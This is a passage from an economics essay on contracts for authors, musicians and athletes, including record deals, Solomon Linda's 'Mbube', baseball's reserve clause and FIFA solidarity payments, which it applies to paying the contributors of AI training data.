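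Scott wrote 16 of the 207 titles and received nearly half of all the money. The publisher Archibald Constable offered him £700 for the copyright to his first novel, *Waverley*, before it was published in 1814. According to Scott's son-in-law and biographer, John Lockhart, Scott replied that £700 was too much if the book failed and too little if it succeeded. They agreed to share the profits instead, and the seventh edition alone paid him £456.

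For his later novels, Scott usually sold Constable the right to print part of the first edition, about 6,700 copies for £3,000, and kept the rights to later editions, so he could charge for each new edition once he knew how the last one had sold.

### Why both sides might want the same contract

Strumpf's (2015) *Comment on "Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship"* offers a simple account of who chooses which contract. In it, the author and publisher disagree about how much a book will earn, and each wants the highest expected payment. If they choose a lump sum, they negotiate some fraction of the average of their two forecasts.

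Suppose the author expects profits of £200, the publisher expects £100, and they split whatever they are bargaining over equally. The lump sum would be £75, half the average of their estimates. With half profits, the author expects £100 and the publisher expects £50. Both prefer half profits, because the lump sum would give the author only £75 and the publisher would expect to keep only £25 after paying it.

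If the author and publisher swap forecasts, both prefer the lump sum, which is still £75. The author expects only £50 from half profits, and the publisher expects £125 after paying the lump sum but only £100 from sharing. In general, the two sides choose a share when the author is clearly more optimistic and a lump sum when the publisher is.

The auction research described earlier supports this, since a buyer with good prospects would rather pay cash than a share of the proceeds. So a developer that tests a dataset and then offers a flat fee may have liked the results, or it may only want to avoid the cost of tracking use.

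In the real contracts Strumpf studies, books on half profits seem to have been less profitable than books sold for a lump sum. The median author on half profits received £47, which implies a total profit of roughly £93, while the median lump sum was £224. This is one of several puzzles he finds, because if authors were good at forecasting their own success, the opposite should have been true. Perhaps authors were too hopeful, or perhaps publishers refused to buy the weaker books outright, as Longman did with Bray.

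Both before and after the 1814 law, 58% of titles came with a lump sum, even though the law added distant years of income that nobody could forecast and so should also have changed which contract people chose.

The increase also seems too large for a longer copyright to explain. If a book's profits halve every five years, only 2% of them arrive after the 28th year, yet publishers more than tripled their payments to young authors, including lump sums usually paid before or around publication. Strumpf suggests that publishers may have been paying extra to keep promising writers, although a contract for several books would have done this more directly. The evidence on young authors is limited, with five titles from each period.

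It is also puzzling that Strumpf sees no sign of publishers signing authors like Scott to long contracts, even though so much of the publishers' money had come to depend on one author. Record labels later made long contracts standard.

### How a record deal works

A recorded song involves two copyrights. One covers the music and words and belongs at first to the songwriters. The other covers the recording and belongs at first to whoever arranged to make it, often the label. A singer who writes her own material can therefore keep the copyright in her songs, or license it through a music publisher, while the label owns the recordings.

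In a traditional record deal, the label pays the artist an advance and pays for the recording. It owes her a royalty on what the recording earns, but it keeps that royalty until it has recouped the advance and the recording costs. It usually pays for promotion without recouping the cost. If the record fails, the artist keeps the advance.

The contract also gives the label options. The artist commits to a first album, and the label may then demand a second and a third on terms fixed at the start. The artist has no matching right to insist on another album or to leave.

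An artist can sell well and still receive nothing after the advance. Suppose a label pays a singer a £150,000 advance and spends £100,000 on recording her album. Her royalty is 25%, of which 3.5 points go to the producer, leaving her 21.5%. The album brings the label £1 million. Her royalties come to £215,000 against £250,000 of recoupable costs, so she is £35,000 short of recouping.

The label has paid out £250,000 for the advance and recording, £35,000 to the producer and, say, £300,000 for marketing, which leaves it £415,000 ahead before overheads. It covered its costs when the album had earned about £570,000, but the singer will see no royalties until it has earned £1.16 million, because the label recovers its money from all of the revenue while she repays the advance and recording costs from her 21.5% alone. Many contracts also put every album into one account, so if the label takes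 up its option and spends another £250,000 on a second album, the first album's future royalties will go towards repaying that too.

The contract amounts to a lump sum plus a threshold share. The singer gets £150,000 whatever happens, and 21.5% of everything above £1.16 million.

### Streaming and the terms artists get

The fullest public evidence on these contracts comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which obtained data from the three largest music companies, Sony, Universal and Warner. The CMA's *Music and streaming final report* (2022) also cites research finding that, between 2014 and 2020, the top 0.4% of artists had 63% to 65% of British streams, the top 1% had 78% to 80%, and the top 10% had 98%. Music streaming is therefore nearly as unequal as the example of the thousand works, in which the top 1% hold 91% of the value.

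An artist with 12 million British streams a year earns about £12,000 from them before recoupment, and more than 99% of artists have fewer streams than that. In one of the CMA's illustrations, an artist with a £50,000 advance and a million British streams a month recoups in the sixth year. An artist with the same advance and half a million streams a month, enough to put her in the top 3%, still hasn't recouped after ten years. She receives a larger share of what her music earns, 24% compared with 19% for the more popular artist, because she never pays back the whole advance.

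The terms of new contracts improved over the decade the CMA studied. The table covers deals for more than one track that the three companies signed with artists new to them.

| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average royalty rate | 19.7% | 23.3% |
| Average number of albums or similar recordings, including the label's options | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Contracts in which the label owns the recordings for ever | 66% | 26% |
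| Average years the label keeps the copyright after the contract ends | 50 | 30 |
| Average advance, in 2021 prices | £147,500 | £153,200 |

Artists gained on every row. One likely reason is that a musician can now put her work on streaming services for a small fee instead of signing with a label. The averages hide large differences between artists, though, and an artist who signed in 1985 is still on the terms agreed then unless the label agrees to change them. The CMA decided against a full investigation, partly because it didn't think one would help creators much.

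Labels have since changed some of the old contracts. By 2022 all three companies had begun to disregard old unrecouped balances for some artists. In July 2025, after talks convened by ministers, they committed to a wider set of principles. The UK government's *New label-led measures to boost income for UK music creators* lists the terms. Labels should ignore unrecouped advances on contracts from before 2000 if the artist has had no advance since. They should also respond within 60 days to requests to renegotiate an old contract, though they don't have to agree to a better rate.

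Artists can now apply to each company's scheme, according to *Targeted support now available for UK catalogue artists, songwriters and session musicians*, a notice from the BPI, the labels' trade body. Minimum fees for session musicians also rose on 1 January 2026, by 40% for pop recordings and 15% for classical.

The government promised to review the results after a year. The BBC's *Record labels agree to boost 'insulting' musicians' pay* reported that Chris Bryant, the minister who led the talks, said the government could still legislate if musicians were no better off. In a statement on the Music Producers Guild website, musicians' groups doubted the labels' estimates of what the package was worth. Music Week's *'A sustainable music ecosystem that truly supports creators'* lists their remaining demands, which include a minimum digital royalty rate for every contract regardless of its date,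 a write-off of all unrecouped balances after 20 years, and a right to take back the recordings.

### The sale of "Mbube"

Solomon Linda's contract did not include a royalty that could be renegotiated. His story is told in *Awakening the Lion in the Jungle* by Owen Dean, the lawyer who later acted for Linda's estate, and published by Dean's law firm, Spoor & Fisher. Linda was a Zulu singer who worked as a storeroom cleaner at Gallo, a record company in Johannesburg. In 1939 he recorded a song there called "Mbube" ("lion") and improvised its best-known melody on the third take. The record sold well in South Africa.

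In the early 1950s a copy reached the American folk singer Pete Seeger, who transcribed it but misheard the Zulu chant as "Wimoweh". His version became a hit. In 1952 Linda assigned his copyright to Gallo for ten shillings, or half a pound. In the early 1960s three American songwriters turned the song into "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" for the pop group the Tokens, and it went to number one. Disney used it in *The Lion King* in the 1990s. By 2006, one estimate put its total earnings at $15 million.

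Linda died in 1962 and left 145 rand. His widow signed over whatever rights she held to Folkways, an American publisher, in the early 1980s, and his daughters did the same in 1992. A ruling in a dispute between two American publishers awarded the heirs 10% of the income from performances, but Dean writes that nobody put the ruling into effect. From 1991 to 2000 the family received perhaps $17,000 in royalties, according to their lawyer, quoted in a Macmillan case study.

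After the journalist Rian Malan wrote about the family in 2000, Dean found a way around all three signatures. Under a British law of 1911 that had also applied in South Africa, copyright that an author had sold returned to his estate 25 years after his death, which for Linda was 1987. The right went to the executor and not directly to the family, so Dean argued that the widow and daughters had signed away something they did not own. His argument depended on the ten-shilling sale being valid, so he opposed a suggestion to have it set aside.

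The estate could not sue Abilene, the American company that controlled "The Lion Sleeps Tonight", in a South African court. In 2004 the estate sued Disney instead, and persuaded the court to attach more than 200 of Disney's South African trademarks, including Mickey Mouse. Dean thought the real damages in South Africa were at most about 20,000 rand, but he claimed more than a million dollars to get Disney's attention and counted on bad publicity to add pressure. Disney failed to have the trademarks released.

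Abilene settled in February 2006, days before the trial. It paid a lump sum for past use, promised a percentage of its worldwide receipts for ten years, and acknowledged Linda as a co-writer. The amount was confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Lion Sleeps Tonight' copyright suit is settled*. A Netflix film later put the amount at about 3.5 million rand for each daughter. The daughters had expected far more and accused the lawyers and trustees of taking the money. Dean denies this and writes that Malan investigated and found no evidence. The payments have ended, and the South African copyright has expired.

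The lump sum was only one reason Linda earned so little. He had little education and no political rights, the buyer was his employer, and the price was trivial even for a song that had sold only in South Africa. Even with a fair price and independent advice, he might have sold outright and missed nearly all of the later money. A royalty would have helped only if someone had paid it, and the history of the 10% award makes that doubtful.

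The case also shows how hard it can be to decide what share of a hit belongs to the original work. Dean concedes that only a fairly small part of the income from "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" came from "Mbube", because the English words and new arrangement made it a pop hit. Disney went further and argued that Linda had picked up a traditional tune. Because of the settlement, no court had to rule on either point.

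### Do hits pay for the failures?

Record labels defend their contracts by arguing that a few hits have to cover the losses on the other acts. Suppose a label spends £500,000 on each of ten acts, and nine of them bring in £150,000 each after royalties. The tenth has to bring in £3.65 million for the label to break even. If the label paid that act a much larger share, it would have to sign fewer beginners or offer them less.

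The same trade-off appears among the thousand works. If the buyer pays everyone a $400 advance and keeps its total spending at $549,500, each person who made a hit gets $15,350, including the advance. That is a royalty of about 15% instead of 50%. Before anyone knows which works are hits, a cautious contributor with $20,000 in savings would value this contract at about $512, compared with $302 for a plain half share, so she would happily accept the lower royalty.

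How many acts fail is less clear. The BPI has said that about one label investment in ten breaks even. The CMA found from the companies' own accounts that 30% to 40% of the major labels' active British artists were profitable worldwide, and that the labels expected another 5% to 10% to become so within five years. Both figures may be right, because an active roster leaves out many acts the label has already dropped. Neither figure measures how many artists have recouped. An artist can be unrecouped and still very profitable for the label, as the singer with the £1 million album shows, so an unrecouped account is not necessarily a failure.

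The argument is a good reason to pay beginners a modest royalty, but a weaker reason for a label to own a recording for ever, or to keep paying a 1985 rate on a song that succeeded decades ago. A label could answer that it counted on income from old hits when it set today's advances. This is partly true, since music more than a year old made up 86% of British streams in 2021, up from 76% in 2017. But then older artists are subsidising new ones, which they never agreed to do.

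Smaller labels say they are struggling too. Music Week's *AIM CEO Gee Davy calls on government to back 'urgent investigation'* reports that the head of the independent labels' association wants ministers to help examine what it costs to record and release music. Better figures would help settle how much of the income from hits goes to new acts.

### What a known record is worth

In a catalogue sale, the owner of an old song or recording sells all of its future income for a lump sum, after the uncertainty about its success has passed rather than before. The buyer is a music company or an investment fund. These buyers have paid large sums in recent years, partly because old music keeps earning money from streaming.

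Buyers price small catalogues as a multiple of past earnings, so no one has to guess whether a catalogue contains a hit. Gouveia (2026) writes in *The Music Industry Has a Capital Problem* that buyers approach his artists every couple of weeks, ask for royalty statements, and offer five to ten times what the catalogue earned in the previous year. A catalogue that earned £10,000 would fetch £50,000 to £100,000, and one that earned £10 million would fetch a thousand times as much.

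If earnings fall by 5% a year, a buyer that pays ten times last year's earnings gets its money back in the fifteenth year. A buyer that pays five times gets it back in the sixth. The seller's need for cash probably affects where in that range the price falls. Gouveia, who manages artists, now deletes these emails. He thinks that buyers see only about a quarter of an artist's business, and that artists who sell are giving up one work to pay for the next.

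In 1821 Scott similarly sold Constable the copyrights of *Ivanhoe* and three other published novels for 5,000 guineas. That was about £1,300 a novel, nearly twice what Constable had offered for *Waverley*, and Scott had already been paid for the first editions.

Linda also sold after his record had a sales history, but Gallo held the figures and no one else was bidding. A sales history helps sellers only if they can see it and take it to another buyer.

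### Plays and training examples

Several of these terms would transfer easily to AI contracts. A developer could pay an expert an advance and hold options on her next three sets of problems. It could also recoup its own costs from her royalties, as record labels do with studio time. If it charged her royalty account $1,200 for cleaning and formatting and paid a 15% royalty, her work would have to earn $8,000 before she received anything more. The list of recoupable costs could therefore matter more to her than the royalty rate.

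Most streaming royalties depend on counting plays, and training an AI model produces no similar count. Most streaming services pay for a track according to its share of all streams on the service, so a track with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the money set aside for recordings. Royalty statements are based on that count, and catalogue buyers use the statements to set a price. A news archive licensed for grounding could build up a similar record from the developer's logs, but a novelist whose book was used for training would have no such record to show a later buyer. GEMA and STIM can charge an AI music service a percentage of its revenue, but plays of a generated song do not show which training songs contributed to it. McGlynn (2026) observes in *How Artists and Fans Became Powerless* that works once had to be bought or streamed to be worth something, but that for AI licensing "they need only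 be absorbed".

A hit song is also public, so Malan could hear Linda's melody in a Disney film, trace it back to a Johannesburg studio and ask where the money had gone. But if a model became good at tax law because of one writer's 20 worked problems, only the developer could know.

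## Athlete contracts: who pays for those who do not succeed?

A club that signs a teenage athlete knows as little about his future as a label knows about a new singer's. But he plays in public, so after a few seasons rival clubs have watched the same games as his own club, and if he is good, any of them can make him an offer. His first club has also paid for the many athletes who did not succeed, so it needs some way to keep part of what the good ones earn.

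### Why clubs try too few beginners

Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, showed what goes wrong when the first employer can't do this. He assumes that talent is revealed only on the job and that everyone in the industry then sees it. He also assumes that workers can't commit to staying with their first employer at a fixed wage and can't afford their own trial.

Suppose each club has one place to fill and a player's career lasts up to five seasons. Of every ten beginners, one is a star who brings in $10 million a season, three are mediocre and bring in $3 million each, and six bring in nothing. Everyone learns which is which after the first season. The average beginner therefore brings in $1.9 million in his first season, and for simplicity we assume he plays it for no salary.

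A known mediocre player brings in $1.1 million more than the average beginner, so clubs bid his salary up to $1.1 million. They bid a star's salary up to $8.1 million for the same reason. Each club then keeps $1.9 million a season whoever it hires. The club that discovered the star gains nothing from the discovery, because it has to match its rivals' offers to keep him.

Mediocre players keep their places for all five seasons because no club can do better this year by replacing one with a beginner, although the clubs together could do better over time by doing so. The table compares this market with one in which clubs keep only the stars and give every other place to a beginner.

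| | Mediocre players stay | Only stars stay |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners tried each season, per 100 places | 38 | 71 |
| Established stars, per 100 places | 15 | 29 |
| Average revenue per place each season | $3.7 million | $4.2 million |
| A star's salary | $8.1 million | $5.8 million |

The second column shows what would happen if beginners could buy their own trials. Each would pay up to $2.3 million for a one-in-ten chance of earning $5.8 million a season for four seasons. Few 18-year-olds have $2.3 million, so the market stays at the outcome in the first column, with fewer stars who each earn more. Terviö argues that high incomes in entertainment, management and entrepreneurship may come from this shortage of trials rather than a shortage of talented people. The problem is worst where first impressions are least reliable and trials cost the most, as in film, where a studio has to make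 a film to find out whether an unknown actor can carry it.

### Evidence from football

*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (2022) tests this prediction on football managers (head coaches). It uses four decades of results to estimate each experienced manager's ability when a new club hired him. More than a fifth of these hires were "substandard", meaning worse than the average recent beginner. Around 40% were "mediocre", meaning below the standard that would maximise managers' average ability in the long run.

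Replacing the mediocre hires with beginners would raise average ability by 0.1 standard deviations, a modest gain. If ability follows a bell curve, that would move a typical manager past about 4% of his peers.

Terviö's model explains the hiring of mediocre people better than it explains the hiring of substandard ones, because even a club that cares only about next season should prefer an average beginner to someone worse. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* attributes the preference for experienced but weak managers to clubs' lack of cash. A club that could not survive one disastrous season might reasonably choose a manager it knows is weak over a beginner who could be terrible.

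The evidence on players is weaker. *The Age-Wage-Productivity Puzzle* (Scarfe, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) compared pay with performance in Major League Soccer, the top league in the United States and Canada. Performance peaked at about 26, but pay kept rising into the early thirties. A 30-year-old earned roughly 40% more than a 20-year-old who played equally well.

Scarfe and colleagues checked several explanations. The league's wage agreements made little difference, and players' popularity, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, followed performance more closely than pay. Older players might also contribute leadership that match statistics don't measure, but teams that chose more players of around 30 won slightly fewer games than others with the same average wage. A longer record does help to predict how a young player will perform, which fits Terviö's account of clubs paying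 extra for people they already know. The researchers call this evidence limited and the puzzle unsolved.

### The reserve clause and the star system

Employers can address Terviö's problem by stopping successful workers from leaving. *Financing Talent Development* (Miceli, 2020) compares two industries that did so. In 1876 the owners of baseball's new National League agreed to "reserve" their best players, and later extended the rule to all players. A player could not negotiate with another club even after his contract expired, so he had to accept his club's terms or leave baseball. The rule lasted until an arbitration panel sided with the players in 1975.

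Hollywood studios ran a similar system from about 1930 to 1960. They scouted for promising actors, trained them and signed the best to exclusive seven-year contracts, the longest that California law allowed. A studio could also lend its stars to other studios. Miceli quotes a historian's estimate that one real star could pay for 15 or 20 failures.

The economist Simon Rottenberg showed in 1956 why baseball's reserve clause does not stop the richest clubs from hiring all the best players. The owners had defended the clause by claiming that it did. Suppose a player is worth $5 million to a New York club and $3 million to his present club in a smaller city. Under the reserve clause, his club sells his contract to New York for something in between. Under free agency, he moves to New York and collects the money himself. He ends up in New York either way, and the clause affects only whether he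 or his old club is paid for the move.

Miceli offers a better defence, that the clause pays for training. Suppose a successful player is worth $2 million to his club. Spending $25,000 on a prospect gives him a 5% chance of success, and spending $100,000 gives him a 10% chance. If the club keeps the whole $2 million, the extra $75,000 brings it an expected $100,000, so the club spends it. If successful players receive half of what they are worth, the extra spending brings the club only $50,000, so it stops at $25,000.

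After training costs, the average prospect is worth $100,000 in the first case and $75,000 in the second. In theory, prospects would do best to take all their money at the start and play for nothing if they succeed. The few who succeed would pay for everyone's training, and nobody would bear risk. Miceli accepts that no star would think this fair, and his more realistic version includes a minimum salary for those who succeed.

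Miceli's model also gives the employer all the bargaining power. If a prospect's best alternative is a job paying $20,000, the club offers him $20,000 and keeps the other $80,000. The need to recover training costs can therefore justify holding on to successful players, but it isn't evidence that their starting pay was high enough. The arithmetic also depends on how many prospects fail. Miceli roughly estimates that one minor-league player in nine advances, but he gets this by comparing the number of major- and minor-league teams, not by following players' careers.

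Hollywood's system collapsed after court cases weakened the studios and film-makers began to want actors who had already learned to act. Baseball kept a shorter version of its system, in which players become free agents after six years in the major leagues. Miceli sees the rule's survival under a strong union as evidence that players accept the need to pay for training.

Another possible reason is that when only some players become free agents each winter, clubs have fewer to choose from and bid more for each of them. Marvin Miller, who led the union in the 1970s, later recalled fearing that the owners would release everyone at once and flood the market. The union's members then were also players who had already reached the major leagues, so it had less reason to worry about those still trying to get there.

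### What young players earn

Other leagues limit young players' pay more directly. The National Basketball Association sets the salaries of first-round draft picks on a scale based on draft order. Their contracts guarantee two seasons and give the club an option on each of the next two. In the National Football League, drafted players sign for four years, and clubs hold an option on a fifth year for first-round picks. In both leagues, a star costs his club a small part of his market price for as long as the options last.

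A baseball player usually earns close to the minimum salary, now $780,000, for about his first three seasons. Arbitrators can then raise his pay until he becomes a free agent. The best players who have not yet reached arbitration split a $50 million bonus pool, which works like a small threshold share for young stars.

These terms are now in dispute. MLB locked out its players on 2 December 2026 after talks on a new labour agreement failed (*Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026)). CBS News' *MLB institutes lockout as owners push salary cap* (2026) reports that the main disagreement is over the owners' demand for a salary cap. The union first asked for a $1.5 million minimum salary and a $180 million bonus pool (Miami Herald, *MLBPA Makes First CBA Proposal Featuring Major Change*). The league has offered a $1 million minimum and a pool 30% larger than today's, as part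 of a package that includes the cap.

The two sides are much closer on the six-year rule. The union asked to cut it to five years only for players who have reached 30, and the league said in June that it would accept this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither side has proposed free agency for a 24-year-old star, which fits Miceli's view, although the union may just be asking for what it thinks it can get.

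The league also wants to limit signing bonuses. CBS (2026) describes a proposed limit of $200 million in total for the draft and another $200 million for players from abroad. The union says the proposals would take more than $1 billion from new players over five years. In Miceli's model, signing bonuses compensate players for the seasons in which they will be cheap. A tight limit would let clubs keep those cheap seasons while paying less for them.

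### Trading upside for security

A young player can also sell his later seasons early. In 2019 Ozzie Albies, a 22-year-old second baseman, signed with the Atlanta Braves for seven years and $35 million, with club options on two more seasons at $7 million each. He secured guaranteed money before an injury could end his career, and the club could keep him at a low salary if he continued to play well.

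The two options alone would save the club $26 million if it used both and a good second baseman cost $20 million a season by the time they came up. If the player is no longer good enough, the club can let him go. Clubs still sign such deals, and MLB Trade Rumors' *The Opener* (2026) lists an eight-year extension for Carson Benge of the New York Mets among its headlines at the start of December.

We cannot tell from the contract alone how much pay a player gives up for this security, because nobody can observe the career he would have had without it. But we can work out how much a cautious player might be willing to give up. Suppose he has $1 million and, without the contract, is equally likely to earn $100 million over nine seasons or to get injured and earn only $2 million. He would earn $51 million on average, but with the logarithmic preferences used earlier he would accept any guaranteed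 sum above about $16 million. A club that offered him $35 million would make him much better off and still save $16 million on average.

The price of the insurance therefore depends mostly on bargaining, and a player under the six-year rule has only one club to bargain with. Fernando Tatis Jr. did much better in 2021, when he signed a 14-year, $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres after only two seasons in the major leagues. The next year he received an 80-game suspension for using performance-enhancing drugs, but the contract remained in force.

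### Selling a share of future earnings

Tatis had already sold part of that money. In 2017, when he was 18 and in the minor leagues, the investment firm Big League Advance paid him $2 million for 10% of his baseball earnings over 25 years. According to Cooley (2025), the law firm that represents Big League Advance, players who never reach the major leagues owe the company nothing.

The $2 million price valued Tatis's whole career at $20 million. His Padres contract alone would bring the firm $34 million, or 17 times what it paid, which is close to Hollywood's ratio of one star to 15 or 20 failures. But the money arrives over many years. If the Padres' payments were spread evenly from 2021 to 2034 and the firm could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the $34 million would have been worth about $13 million in 2017, enough to cover six such $2 million payments to players.

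The deal could still have been a good one for Tatis when he signed it. If a player with logarithmic preferences has $20,000 in savings and will earn either $340 million or nothing, he gains from selling 10% of his earnings for $2 million unless his chance of success is above about 98%. But he would also gain from a much worse deal. If his chance of success were one in five, the 10% would be worth $6.8 million on average, yet he would sell it for as little as about $530. Real players would surely hold out for more, but a poor player's willingness to sign is still very weak evidence that the price is fair. To get a fair price, he needs several firms competing to buy the share.

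Tatis stopped paying in 2024, and the firm took him to arbitration that September. He sued in June 2025, arguing that the firm was an unlicensed lender and the contract an illegal loan. On 11 September 2025 the arbitrator ordered him to pay about $3.74 million (Bell (2025), in *San Diego Padres Right Fielder Loses Breach of Contract Arbitration*). Of this, $3.23 million is for missed payments and the rest is for interest, lawyers' fees and costs.

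Tatis asked a San Diego court to cancel the award, but the court refused in May 2026 (Times of San Diego, 2026). Judge Judy Bae ruled that he should have argued before the arbitration began that the contract was illegal. His lawyer said he would probably appeal, according to Courthouse News' *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen*.

The court did not decide whether such contracts are legal. Bae agreed with Tatis that California law applies, although Tatis signed in the Dominican Republic and the firm is based in Delaware. Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026) reported that, according to Tatis's lawyer, Bae also found that the firm can count as a lender. In his lawsuit, Tatis alleged that the firm did not adequately explain that the deal carried an annual interest rate of 90% over some periods.

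Whether a contract for a share of a player's earnings is a loan depends mainly on who bears the risk, according to *Chalk Talk*, from the law firm Venable. The contract resembles an investment if the player owes nothing when he fails, and a debt if the investor is sure to get its money back. Courts may also ask whether a young player understood the bargain. Francisco Mejía, a catcher who sued in 2018, said he had a ninth-grade education, spoke little English and had no interpreter. He withdrew the case before any court ruled on it. Venable advises firms to translate the contract, give examples of possible payouts and make sure the player has his own lawyer.

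Players can also insure one another without an investor. Pando, an American company, has organised pools in which minor-league players promise a tenth of any major-league earnings above a threshold and divide the money equally among themselves. Suppose ten players join and one earns $30 million above the threshold. He pays in $3 million, and each member, including him, receives $300,000. If each player has a one-in-nine chance of reaching the major leagues, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of the ten will.

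No investor takes a profit from the pool, but members have to wait until somebody succeeds. Big League Advance, by contrast, paid Tatis while he was still in the minor leagues, when he could spend the money on better food and coaching. The pool, like any equal pool, also needs members who think their chances are similar.

### Football's payments to early clubs

Football instead rewards the people who find and train talent through transfer fees, which a club has to pay to sign a player still under contract with another club. In the example of five-season careers, a fee of $11 million for each star would add $1.1 million to the average value of a beginner. He would then be worth $3 million to his first club, as much as a mediocre player who asked for no salary, so any higher fee would lead clubs to try more beginners. The star would pay for this through a lower salary, but he would still be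 rich.

A transfer fee goes to the club that sells the player, which is often not the one that trained him. FIFA, football's world governing body, therefore takes 5% of the fee for an international transfer as a "solidarity contribution" and divides it among the clubs that trained the player between the ages of 12 and 23. Each season from 12 to 15 earns a club 0.25% of the fee, and each season from 16 to 23 earns 0.5%. If a player moves for €100 million, the village club that trained him from 12 to 15 receives €1 million. It receives another payment if he moves again for a fee before his contract runs out.

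This is a royalty to early contributors that avoids having to measure how much of a striker's skill came from his village club. The payment depends on the number of seasons he spent there, which officials can check from registration records, and is a percentage of the price another club has paid for him. This is crude, because a club that taught him everything gets the same as one that left him on the bench. But all clubs accept the same table of percentages before anyone knows which boy will be worth €100 million.

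The payments have two weak points. A player who waits for his contract to expire can move without a fee, so the 5% share is worth nothing. The clubs owed money also have to be identified and paid. FIFA estimated that they used to receive only a fraction of what they were owed, and in 2022 it opened a clearing house that uses electronic records of players' careers to collect and distribute the money.

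The same rule could work where data passes through several hands before it reaches a developer. Suppose a village records its elders speaking a rare language, a university transcribes the recordings and a data company sells the collection to a developer for $1 million. A 5% levy would give the village and the university $50,000 to split according to a fixed table. They would get nothing if the developer collected the recordings itself, because there would be no sale to levy.

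### How data differs from a player

An athlete can play for only one club at a time, so a club loses him when a rival hires him. The owner of a dataset can sell it to many developers at once. If a hit is worth $100,000 to each of five developers and its owner gets half of that from each, she earns $250,000. When she sells to the others, the first developer keeps whatever its model learned from the data. It therefore has much less reason than a baseball club to demand exclusive rights, unless it wants to keep the data from its competitors.

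Athletes also have short careers. A six-year rule can cover most of a baseball player's best seasons, and young players accept early extensions in large part because they risk injury. A book doesn't wear out, and a developer can train one model after another on it. Newer material may replace it, but its owner has less need to hurry into a deal. A permanent licence is therefore a larger concession than a permanent contract would be for a 22-year-old pitcher, because the book can stay useful long after his career would have ended.

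The most important difference between clubs and developers is who learns the result. In Terviö's model, clubs try too few beginners because everyone sees who succeeds. A developer that finds a hit in private tests can keep the gain, so it has plenty of reason to go on testing. The usual defence of the reserve clause is that an employer must hold on to its successes to pay for its failures. That defence is much weaker for such a developer, because secrecy already lets it keep the gains from its hits.

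Publishing test results would help contributors but could create Terviö's problem. Suppose a developer spends $50 testing each of the thousand works, or $50,000 in total, and finds the ten hits. If the results are public and rivals bid each hit up to its full value of $100,000, the developer loses its $50,000 and its rivals learn for free which works are hits. The developer needs only $5,000 from each hit to recover the cost, so an option to buy any hit at $95,000 would be enough. The owners of the hits would still get far more than the half share assumed so far.

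The discount is small because the tests are cheap. If the developer also had to spend $1,200 cleaning and formatting each work before testing it, finding the ten hits would cost $1.25 million, more than they are worth. A developer that says it needs low prices to cover its failures should therefore be able to show what the failures cost, as baseball clubs can by pointing to their spending on coaches, stadiums and years of minor-league salaries.

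The comparison with athletes fits people who write new training material better than it fits owners of finished books. A specialist has limited hours, and a developer that has paid for many weak contributors before finding a good one may lose her to a rival. Unlike a shortstop, though, she has no public statistics to show the rival. The first developer knows how much her examples improved its model, but her next employer cannot learn this from her hourly rate. If she had a record of her results and was allowed to share it, she would have something close to free agency after the first contract. The developer could protect its investment with an option on her work for a limited period, as a basketball club does.

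Athletes can also stop playing. During the present lockout, clubs have no players and players have no work, so both sides are under pressure to settle. A specialist can refuse to write more examples, but her old ones keep helping the model even without an agreement.

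## Does a promise of later money shrink the first payment?

Solomon Linda's estate could reopen the sale of "Mbube" only because an old British law returned sold copyrights to an author's heirs. Several modern laws similarly let living authors claim more money, or take back their rights, after a deal proves lopsided. These laws apply whether or not the buyer agrees, unlike options and price escalators, which both parties must accept. Critics object that buyers expect such claims and pay less at the start.

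### Laws that reopen a bargain

Germany's "bestseller clause", section 32a of its *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), requires the buyer to agree to give the author a fair further share if the author's pay proves disproportionately low compared with what the buyer earns from the work. The Federal Ministry of Justice publishes the act in English. A 2021 amendment made claims easier by replacing an older version that applied only if the pay was "conspicuously disproportionate", in the translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Authors cannot waive the right in advance. If the buyer has passed the rights on and a licensee further down the chain makes the money, the author can claim directly from that licensee, a rule that also appears in WIPO's text.

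The best-known claim came from Jost Vacano, chief cameraman on the 1981 film *Das Boot*, who had received a fixed fee of about 204,000 marks (roughly €104,000). He sued in 2008, and appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart awarded him several hundred thousand euros. More than ten years after he first sued, the Federal Court of Justice set aside both awards, at least in part, and ordered new calculations.

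A related rule, section 32, requires fair pay from the outset. *Unreasonable Royalties for Translator* (2009), on the website lg2g.info, describes a translator who had accepted €15 a page for two novels. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice gave her a modest threshold share of sales beyond 5,000 copies, at 0.8% for hardbacks and 0.4% for paperbacks. A €10 paperback that sold 100,000 copies would earn her another €3,800.

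Article 20 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives authors and performers a similar right. They can claim more from the company they signed with, or from whoever takes over its rights, if their pay turns out to be disproportionately low compared with all the later revenue from their work. The article does not apply where a collective bargaining agreement already provides a comparable remedy, or to contracts made by collecting societies.

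American law lets authors take back their rights instead of adjusting the price. Whatever the contract says, an author can end a transfer or licence signed since 1978 during a five-year window that opens after 35 years, with at least two years' notice. This right does not cover "work made for hire", such as an employee's work. In 2012 a federal court in California ruled that Victor Willis, the original lead singer of the Village People, could take back his share of "Y.M.C.A." and other songs without his co-writers joining him.

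### What AI contributors could claim

All these laws correct contracts, so they do nothing for an author whose book a developer copied without one. An author with a contract has to compare her pay with what her work earned. This would be easy for a novelist whose publisher had licensed her book to a developer for $5,000 and given her nothing. It would be much harder if she claimed against the developer under the German clause, because she would have to show how much of a chatbot's revenue came from one novel.

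Only seven of the 24 large data deals described earlier paid the people who made the material, so the claims may be most useful against intermediaries. But a songwriter could not use Article 20 to reopen a licence that a collecting society had granted to an AI music service. The directive also leaves out authors of computer programs, whose code is valuable training material.

The American right to end a contract comes too late for most AI licences. An author who signs a permanent training licence in 2026 cannot end it before 2061, when the developer will probably have replaced the model many times. Even then, the law lets the buyer keep using adaptations it made before the contract ended, and no court has settled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation.

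Experts who write new material may not have the right. American law lets a buyer and a freelancer agree that certain commissioned works are made for hire, including tests and answer material for tests. A developer that commissions problems to test its model could plausibly rely on that category.

The right is more useful for old publishing contracts. Starting in 2026, a novelist who sold a book that came out in 1991 can take back the American rights, if she gave notice in time, and license the book to AI companies herself.

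### Who pays for the later claim

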